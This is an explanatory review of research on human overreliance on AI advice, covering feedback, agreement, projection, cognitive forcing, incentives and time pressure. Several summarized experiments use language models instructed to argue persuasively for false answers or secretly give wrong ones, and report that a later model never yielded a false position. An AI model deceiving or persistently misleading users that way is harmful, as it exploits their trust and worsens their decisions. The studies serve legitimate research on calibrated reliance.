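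A model's low confidence shows that a question is hard for the model, not necessarily for a person. Some questions may be easy for a person but hard for the model, and others may be too hard for either. These differences could also affect what people conclude from a model's mistakes, although Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

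### When leaning on AI for hard questions is reasonable

A higher overreliance rate on hard tasks may be reasonable, because people who can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones do best to follow whichever source is right more often. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 100 hard questions right and a person working alone gets 35. If the person accepts every AI answer, they will accept 50 wrong ones but still get 15 more right than they would alone. On 100 easy questions, the AI might get 95 right and the person 98, so the person would do better to keep their own answers and would accept none of the AI's wrong ones.

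The conclusion changes if the AI's accuracy drops faster than the person's. If the AI got only 25 of the hard questions right, the person should trust their own judgement even though they expect to be wrong most of the time. The AI's average accuracy over all questions can therefore be misleading.

Simulations also suggest that people who overrely on AI more often don't necessarily lose more by it. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), overreliance among simulated users rose from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks became harder. On hard tasks, users overrelied most when the AI was poor, but they lost relatively little because they would also have done badly alone. With a good AI, they overrelied less often but lost more, because they deferred to it too much and rarely used their own judgement. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how real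 people behave.

People can sometimes do better than following whichever source is more accurate on average. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A person may also know that an AI mostly makes one kind of mistake. If a screening program almost never reports a disease that isn't there, a doctor can accept its positive results and spend more time on its negative ones. Both strategies help people decide which answers to check, so they don't have to verify every one.

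Time pressure can make it reasonable to skip an AI's explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time to examine the AI's explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

To rely sensibly on an AI for hard questions, people need to know something about how well it answers them, and they often don't. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who had no information about a model's performance judged it by how often it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. Such agreement is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the questions they most need help with.

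## What do people learn about an AI's reliability from watching it work?

Even people who use an AI system every day may not find out when it goes wrong, because they mostly ask about things they don't already know and often never learn the right answer. When they do see a mistake, they can draw the wrong lesson from it, because they tend to interpret an AI's successes and failures as they would another person's.

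### Learning with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments on whether people stop following an adviser that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments, the researchers used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, as the adviser and told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not the answer was true.

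In Experiments 1 and 2, the adviser was right about all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer and was right about half the time in every group. Any difference between the groups on that question should therefore come from what people had learned about the adviser. The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 did the same task without this feedback.

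| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched to its answer on the fifth, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Four wrong answers in a row made no difference to the adviser's influence when people got no feedback. With feedback, people followed the always-wrong adviser significantly less than the always-right one, but the always-wrong adviser still persuaded most of them.

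These rates are high partly because participants felt very unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimated how many people would have changed their answer by chance, assuming that someone with confidence c would switch with probability (1 − c)/2. Under this assumption, a person who is certain never switches and a person with no idea switches half the time. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21% in Experiment 1, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. The always-wrong adviser persuaded 61% of participants, significantly more than the chance rate, even though they had just learned that it had been wrong four times in a row.

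The students in the first two experiments took part at different times, so they might have differed in motivation or in their attitudes to AI. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so the switch rate on this question is also the overreliance rate. Half the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the answer.

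| Type of advice | Feedback | Overreliance after four right answers | Overreliance after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Among people who had conversations without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so they again showed no sign of having learned which adviser was better. Feedback had a large effect, sometimes reducing overreliance and sometimes increasing it. When the adviser had been right four times, 67% of the people who knew this accepted its one wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't know.

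By Fok and Weld's standard, many of that 67% may have relied on the adviser for good reasons. Participants had felt sure about all of the first four questions, and the feedback showed them that they had got two wrong and the adviser none. Deferring to it on the fifth was sensible, even though it failed. Feedback about past answers, like a stated accuracy figure, can't show people which of the next answers is wrong.

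Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but a good record made both more persuasive. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of this effect. People may therefore have learned that the adviser's answer was a good clue, as they might learn to trust a gauge, rather than built up a relationship with the adviser. On a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, the adviser's record had a larger effect in conversations, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049).

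### High trust at the start

Jones and colleagues found that people tended to trust an unfamiliar adviser at first and grow warier as feedback accumulated, roughly the opposite of what researchers might expect. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with on the first question and 35% on the fourth. In Experiment 2, where people received no feedback, its influence showed no systematic change.

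Experiment 4 tested whether a good record raises trust. It used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and everyone received feedback. The model persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with on the first question and 90% on the fifth, after four right answers, but the increase was not statistically significant. That comparison may understate what people learned, because in this group the model always argued for the truth on the first question but only half the time on the fifth. A better-matched comparison, with a group whose adviser was right half the time, showed a statistically significant rise in persuasion from 74% to 90%. A good record probably raises trust in an AI somewhat, but trust starts so high that it has little room to rise.

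The same experiment compared the model with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those talking to the model recognised it as an AI. Across all five questions, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% of people if they had been right every time and 45% if they had been right half the time.

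The human advisers may have undermined their own record by explaining right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for a true answer, compared with about 5% for the model. One claimed that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". In the closing survey, people recognised that the human advisers with perfect records had made fewer errors than the others, but didn't rate them as more reliable.

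### Noticing errors without losing trust

People without feedback did notice some of the adviser's mistakes. When it disagreed with them in the early conversations of Experiment 3, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right but only 48% of the time if it was wrong. But the people who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

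This ability to resist false claims depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were 90% confident, a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about one point. People are more likely to consult an AI when they are unsure, which is when they are least protected against false claims. Even so, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade.

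Even with feedback, people could not work out why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated how likely it was that the always-wrong adviser had made errors (an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer (5.9). The reason matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be useful on another subject, whereas one told to mislead may be wrong wherever its instructions apply. When there are only two options, an adviser that always argues for the wrong one is as informative as one that is always right, as long as people realise what it is doing.

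These experiments show what can happen when a capable model tries to persuade people. Ordinary assistants may be less convincing when they make accidental errors. The participants, mostly psychology students, weren't paid for correct answers and had five short conversations in one session. Months of use might teach people more. Jones and colleagues also removed some of the clues people normally use to judge an adviser. They cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. Participants couldn't use that method here, because every adviser agreed with them on exactly two of the first four questions, whatever its accuracy.

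### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Agreement can be a useful substitute for feedback. Suppose that a question has two options, a person is right with probability u, an AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

agreement = (1 − u) + (2u − 1)a

A person who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 60% accurate AI on 58% of questions and with a 90% accurate AI on 82%, so they can identify the better AI by how often they agree with it. A person who is right half the time will agree with both on 50% of questions, so they can't tell which is better this way. A person who is right less than half the time will agree more often with a worse AI than with a better one.

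Lu and Yin tested how much people depend on this clue. Participants made 30 predictions about speed dates with a model's help. For the first 20, the researchers chose dates on which at least 80% of people in a pilot study had confidently made the same prediction. The model matched the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, depending on the group. The last ten tasks were the same for everyone and measured reliance. When participants received no information about the model's performance, the level of agreement on the first 20 dates significantly affected how much they relied on it afterwards.

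In a second experiment, participants learned after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Reliance then depended mostly on this figure and no longer on agreement. People therefore seem to rely on agreement only until they have better information. But Lu and Yin point out that ignoring agreement can lose useful information, because agreement and disagreement on particular cases may help distinguish a reliable model from an unreliable one.

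A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed and disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on a prediction they were sure about made people rely on the model less only if they had mostly agreed with it on other predictions they were sure about. If they had mostly agreed with it on predictions they were unsure about, the disagreement made no difference, so people don't simply count disagreements.

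The formula doesn't work when the person's errors and the AI's errors are not independent. A recruiter who overvalues confident speakers would often agree with an AI trained on the decisions of similar recruiters, and could take that agreement as evidence that both were right. An AI without that bias would disagree more often and appear worse, even though it could correct the recruiter's mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people unaware of their own limitations may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could compensate for them.

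### Assuming that AI finds the same things hard

Even when people learn which of an AI's answers were right, they still have to decide what those answers show about other questions. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak pupil gets 80% and 20%. The weak pupil is 20 times as likely as the strong one to get an easy question wrong, but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. A right answer to an easy question reveals little because both pupils usually get those right, but the strong pupil is three times as likely to get a hard question right. A teacher judging a pupil's ability should therefore pay most attention to wrong answers on easy questions and right answers on hard ones.

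That reasoning can mislead people about an AI, whose errors may have little to do with what people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the tendency to apply it anyway "human projection". They describe it with a simple formula, in which λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection):

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

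To test the idea, they gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults and to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy was about the same on questions people found easy as on those they found hard. The 911 people who predicted its performance overestimated it on the easiest questions, where they expected it to get about 90% right, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected about 65%.

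Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one question and re-estimated its chance of getting another right. As predicted, they raised their expectations more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on a question that 80% of people fail raised expectations by about 11 percentage points more than a success on a question that 10% fail. For failures, the difference was about 5 points, which could be hard to detect in people's behavior. This may be why Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in people's use of the AI after errors on easy and hard diagrams.

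Plenty of feedback does not remove the problem. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to an AI or to a randomly chosen person, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should solve ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, for an expected score of 14.4 out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people.

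Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others used the same AI described as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group, and 55% of the Morgan group chose the best plan, compared with 73% of the black-box group. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that presenting an AI as human-like encourages people to assume its abilities follow human patterns. The difference in choosing the best plan is less certain than the difference in giving the AI every problem. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to give the AI every problem, but no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems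 as grade-school or high-school level in the later sample.

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out what someone who projected completely would do in the long run. If they saw the AI beat humans on one type of task, they would conclude that it had more ability and use it for the other type too. If it lost on one, they would abandon it for both. They would never settle on a mixture, using the AI for only one type, even if that was the best choice. Someone who never uses the AI can always continue that way, because they see no evidence that could change their mind. Most participants did choose the best mixture, so real people project only partly.

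People also judge an AI by how human its mistakes seem. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. One group saw understandable mistakes, and the other saw strange ones, in answers that parents had rated as equally useless. If someone asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food would be a strange one. Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes. When participants were offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but these participants had little reason to think so after seeing it fail.

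People project human choices onto AI, as well as human ideas of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the decisions that GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, would make on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

Yet people's intuitions about AI errors are sometimes right. In *When will AI misclassify?*, people accurately predicted which ordinary photographs machines would label incorrectly and what the wrong label would be. For example, they could foresee that a machine might mistake a straw beach umbrella for a broom. People can see what might mislead a machine in a photograph, but a mathematics question may not offer such a clue.

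### How a better model can do worse

People who see an AI answer one question also have to decide which other questions that answer is relevant to. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of these judgements. Each participant predicted whether an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the prediction. The questions came from 79 types of test, including law and arithmetic.

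For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their prediction. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, was unlikely to change their expectations about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It estimated that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's expectations on another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

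They then compared people's predicted expectations with the actual performance of eight language models. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best. If users required 99% confidence, which amounts to treating a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as passing up a right one, GPT-4 came last, because its successes had made people too confident about questions it couldn't answer. Scores in this strict test differed little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392, and they depend on predicted beliefs, since no one in the study used a model.

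An example from Vafa and colleagues shows how a more capable model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones too. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. Someone who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

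### Equal accuracy, unequal trust

People can trust two equally accurate systems to different degrees. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) had 225 participants interact with three made-up classifiers, all 73% accurate, that made their mistakes on easy, difficult or impossible items. Some mistakes lowered perceived accuracy more than others.

In an invented example, a user and two AI systems each answer 100 two-option questions, 50 that people find easy and 50 that they find hard. Working alone, the user gets 45 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones right. Each system gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of the user's.

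| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 50 easy questions | 46 | 34 |
| Right on the 50 hard questions | 34 | 46 |
| Total right | 80 | 80 |
| Questions on which the user agrees with it | 65 | 53 |
| Best score the user can reach by choosing whom to follow on each type | 80 | 91 |

A user who gets no feedback and judges each system by how often it agrees with their own answers will think system A is better. Feedback would show that each system made 20 errors, but that 16 of system B's were on easy questions. A user who assumes that AI finds the same questions easy or hard as people do will still trust system B less.

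System B is nevertheless more useful. The user can answer the easy questions alone, follow system B on the hard ones, and expect 91 right answers. System A can't raise the user's score above 80, because it is weaker on the questions where the user most needs help. But a user who is put off by system B's mistakes on easy questions and stops using it will get only 65 right. To benefit from system B, the user has to judge its accuracy separately for each type of question instead of relying on one overall impression. Lee and See recommended this kind of specific trust.

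### When trust drifts or the system changes

Trust can also rise and fall during a session while the system stays the same. In Srinivasan and Thomason's sessions of 30 problems, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

Some of this drift is probably due to chance. One of the simulated systems was right 71% of the time, and a system with that accuracy has about an 88% chance of making at least two errors in a row over 30 problems. Such a run can make someone trust the next answer less, although it is as likely to be right as any other. Srinivasan and Thomason list giving too much weight to recent events as one possible cause of badly calibrated trust. They also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour during the task, but none of their methods accurately identified when it was high or low. A system may therefore have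 to ask its users how much they trust it.

When a system's quality changes, trust based on its past performance can be out of date. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 24 people had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a false answer, and 96% of them accepted it. The group was small and unsure of its own answers, but the result shows how little a good record prepares people for a first failure. Peters and Scharlau argue that research should pay as much attention to people's ability to distrust a particular AI decision as to ways of fostering trust.

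People who have given up on a system no longer see its answers, so they may also miss its improvements. Dreyfuss and Raux extended their model to a technology that gets better over time. They found that projection first delays adoption and then leads people to use the technology even for tasks that humans still do better.

A new version may also remove the signs by which users recognised errors. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to defend a false answer, it gave up its position in 4.6% of conversations on the questions they later reused with GPT-5. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. A user who had learned that GPT-4.5 might abandon a wrong answer when questioned would have been reassured by GPT-5's persistence, whether or not GPT-5 was right.

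Past results can also mislead people when the system moves on to unfamiliar cases. Partly for that reason, *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, proposed having people debug an AI system to help them rely on it appropriately. Practice at finding a system's errors could teach people what those errors look like. But it also shows them the system's failures before they have seen much of its good work. If they conclude only that the system is worse than they thought, they will reject more of its right answers along with the wrong ones, as people did when Li and colleagues warned them about an overconfident AI.

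## Do people follow wrong advice because they have stopped thinking it through?

A common explanation for overreliance is that people mostly don't look at an AI's answers closely enough to find its mistakes and learn from them. On this view, they apply a general rule, such as "the AI is usually right", to each answer without examining the reasons. The idea draws on dual-process theory in psychology, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind that people use sparingly because it takes effort.

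The main alternative explanation is the cost-benefit account, in which people check an answer when the likely benefit is worth the effort. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that people will leave many answers unchecked. But people who weigh benefit against effort should check more when more is at stake or when a check is likely to expose a mistake, whereas people who have stopped thinking should miss even obvious mistakes.

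### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested whether people catch more errors when a system's design makes them think. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI listed each meal's ingredients and suggested a swap. For a quarter of the meals, the list left out the main source of carbohydrate, an error participants could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph.

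Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. When the AI was wrong about the source of carbohydrate, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% without forcing and 27% with it. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

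Accuracy over all the meals was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (about 67%) than without it (72%). The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain on the meals where it was wrong.

People handled the AI's wrong suggestions better when they liked and trusted the system less. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), although they did not like or trust them significantly less on average. A company that chose its design by customer ratings could therefore pick one that leads people to follow more wrong advice.

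A newer experiment, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect on overreliance. The researchers asked 300 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Some participants saw its prediction immediately, and others made their own before seeing it. About half of each group also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction.

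People who decided first accepted significantly more of the wrong predictions. They also took longer over the study (16.4 minutes against 13.8), so haste doesn't explain their extra errors. Deciding first had no overall effect on reported trust, but explanations raised trust among people who decided first (from 3.20 to 3.34 out of 5) and lowered it among the others (from 3.25 to 3.09). Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. As in earlier studies, reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI (r = .25).

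The two experiments may have had different results because thinking could help more in one task than in the other. A person who studies a photograph of a meal can see the rice that the AI missed. Nothing in a student's record shows for certain that the student will drop out, so someone who studies it for longer may only become less sure. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Their participants were right 67% of the time before seeing the advice, and the AI was right 73% of the time, so some openness was reasonable. Fogliato and colleagues, in an earlier study cited by Spillner and colleagues, found that veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often. The radiologists may have thought harder, or they may only have become attached to their first answers.

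Even people who have worked out the right answer don't always use it to judge the AI's answer. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote replies to staff questions, using company documents and a language model's drafts. Forcing designs improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the model's fabrications. Some people who had already written a correct reply added the model's text to the end of it, even when the two conflicted.

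### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. The experiments used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

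In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the appealing wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Their confidence was also higher overall (77% against 65%) and did not fall significantly when they happened to face more faulty answers.

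The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its faulty answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record what people would have answered before consulting it, but the effect can be roughly estimated from their other figures. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy on the faulty questions by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those questions. Assuming access affected accuracy only when people consulted the chatbot, they gave about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. By this estimate, most of the people who followed a faulty answer would have been wrong without it.

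That is still a lot of lost answers, but it doesn't show that people had stopped thinking. They could have worked through the question, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot gave the same answer. They could also have assumed that a well-known chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, which would have been reasonable for people who got fewer than half of the questions right alone. Across the two kinds of question, people with access averaged about 51% right, so using a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not lower their scores. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational, but they count every wrong answer that a person adopts after consulting the chatbot as surrender, whatever the reason.

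The gap between 92.7% and 79.8% is some evidence that people were not completely inattentive. The experimenters randomly chose which answers were faulty, so people who never examined the answers and had no views of their own would have followed correct and faulty answers equally often.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Most experiments make people choose an answer, so they can't show whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers chose six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, because the study's language model nearly always got them wrong.

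In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could ask one. Three later experiments also measured accuracy. Among people whose pay didn't depend on their answers, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with it got 9.2% right. One of these three experiments also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

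Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, since nobody told them the right answers as they went along and few people could check the colour of a cartoon turtle from memory. The experiment didn't name the model, and leading chatbots often answered most of the same questions correctly when the researchers tried them in July 2026. Someone used to those chatbots had reason to expect a right answer.

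People without AI had little confidence in their answers. They rated it at about 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so they judged themselves roughly accurately. It makes sense for someone who is 30% sure of an answer to replace it with one from a source that is usually right, and someone who then feels 76% sure has no reason to say "I don't know". People who used the AI went wrong by overestimating its accuracy on these questions. The experiments don't show whether they formed that opinion carefully or just found a fluent answer convincing, and Marcoccia and colleagues list both trust and fluency among the explanations they have yet to test.

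People were reluctant to admit ignorance even without AI. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those without AI declined 21% of the questions and got 33% right, so only about 42% of their answers were correct, and they would have earned more by declining every question.

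### Paying people to be right

If people accept faulty answers because they aren't trying, they should catch more of them when they are paid for being right. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they were right. In their second experiment, they gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it.

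| Experiment | Condition | Followed right answers | Followed faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (359 people) | No pay, feedback or time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 (485 people) | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3 (450 people) | No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3 | Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

With pay and feedback, people followed far fewer faulty answers and slightly more right ones. They must have examined the answers more closely. Feedback may also have lowered their opinion of the chatbot, but that alone would have made them reject more of its right answers too. On a question that everyone answered without AI, pay and feedback also raised accuracy from 42% to 64%, so people had been capable of doing better. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback.

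In the film experiments, pay without feedback had a smaller effect. In the last of them, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Giving people 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one raised their accuracy from 7% to 14%. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, but it seems unlikely that many did, because people without AI got 27% right with or without the same pay.

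These results rule out the strongest version of the inattention account, in which people can't help accepting what the AI tells them. They don't favour a milder version over the cost-benefit account, since both predict that people think harder when they have more to gain. Neither study shows that people weighed effort and reward well. People given pay and feedback still followed 58% of the faulty answers, perhaps because the reward was too small or because many of them couldn't solve the problem.

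### Working against the clock

If people accept advice because it lets them avoid thinking, time pressure should increase overreliance. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that their 30-second limit made people worse at telling right answers from faulty ones. But the limit also left people less time to consult the chatbot, and Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) found that time pressure can increase overreliance on AI. In the second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to solve as many logic puzzles as they could, choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Among people who saw the advice immediately, overreliance was 59% for those with timers on the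 screen and 41% for those without. That measure includes accepting the inferior medicines, which earned half marks.

Accepting more advice let people nearly double their pace for a small loss of accuracy, which is a reasonable trade on the cost-benefit account. Among people who saw the advice immediately, the time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. People without AI also sped up, but their accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

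An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues fits the inattention account better. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with timers, they kept roughly the same pace without them. People who were adjusting their effort to the situation should have slowed down, unless they had become quicker at the puzzles. In both experiments, people who overrelied more than most in the first half usually did so in the second half too, which suggests a stable habit or a fixed opinion of the AI.

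Speed is a poor guide to why people overrely on AI, because a quick answer can come from carelessness or from a settled belief that the AI is good. In the second experiment, people who overrelied more answered faster. But when Spillner's participants decided first, they were slower and accepted more wrong advice.

### Do people who enjoy thinking resist better?

"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If overreliance comes from not thinking, people with a high need for cognition should be better at resisting wrong advice. With the ordinary designs in the food experiment, they weren't. When the AI was wrong, those high in need for cognition found the main source of carbohydrate 8% of the time, and those low in it 9%. The forcing designs raised these figures to 29% and 26%. But only people with a high need for cognition also became significantly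 better at choosing the best complete swap, so forcing may widen the gap between people who like thinking and people who don't.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking, consulted the chatbot less. But once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely to follow a faulty answer. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave found no significant link between need for cognition and following the chatbot's advice, though a link appeared when they combined all their experiments. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant relationship between need for cognition and overreliance. Enjoying thinking may therefore affect whether people ask an AI more than what they do with its answer.

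Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor, and was linked to following the chatbot in both of Shaw and Nave's first two experiments. This fits the idea that people accept wrong answers because they think highly of the AI. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer faulty answers in the first experiment, perhaps because they were more inclined to check the answers or better able to see the mistakes.

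### What people do on the screen

Recording clicks and scrolling is a more direct way to see whether people examine an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions of 77 people as they used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured how far those errors affected people's finished work. They then used a program to group similar sequences of actions and compared overreliance between the groups.

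While planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to scroll through the instructions or the article before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items on their own, while people with high overreliance went back to it for each item.

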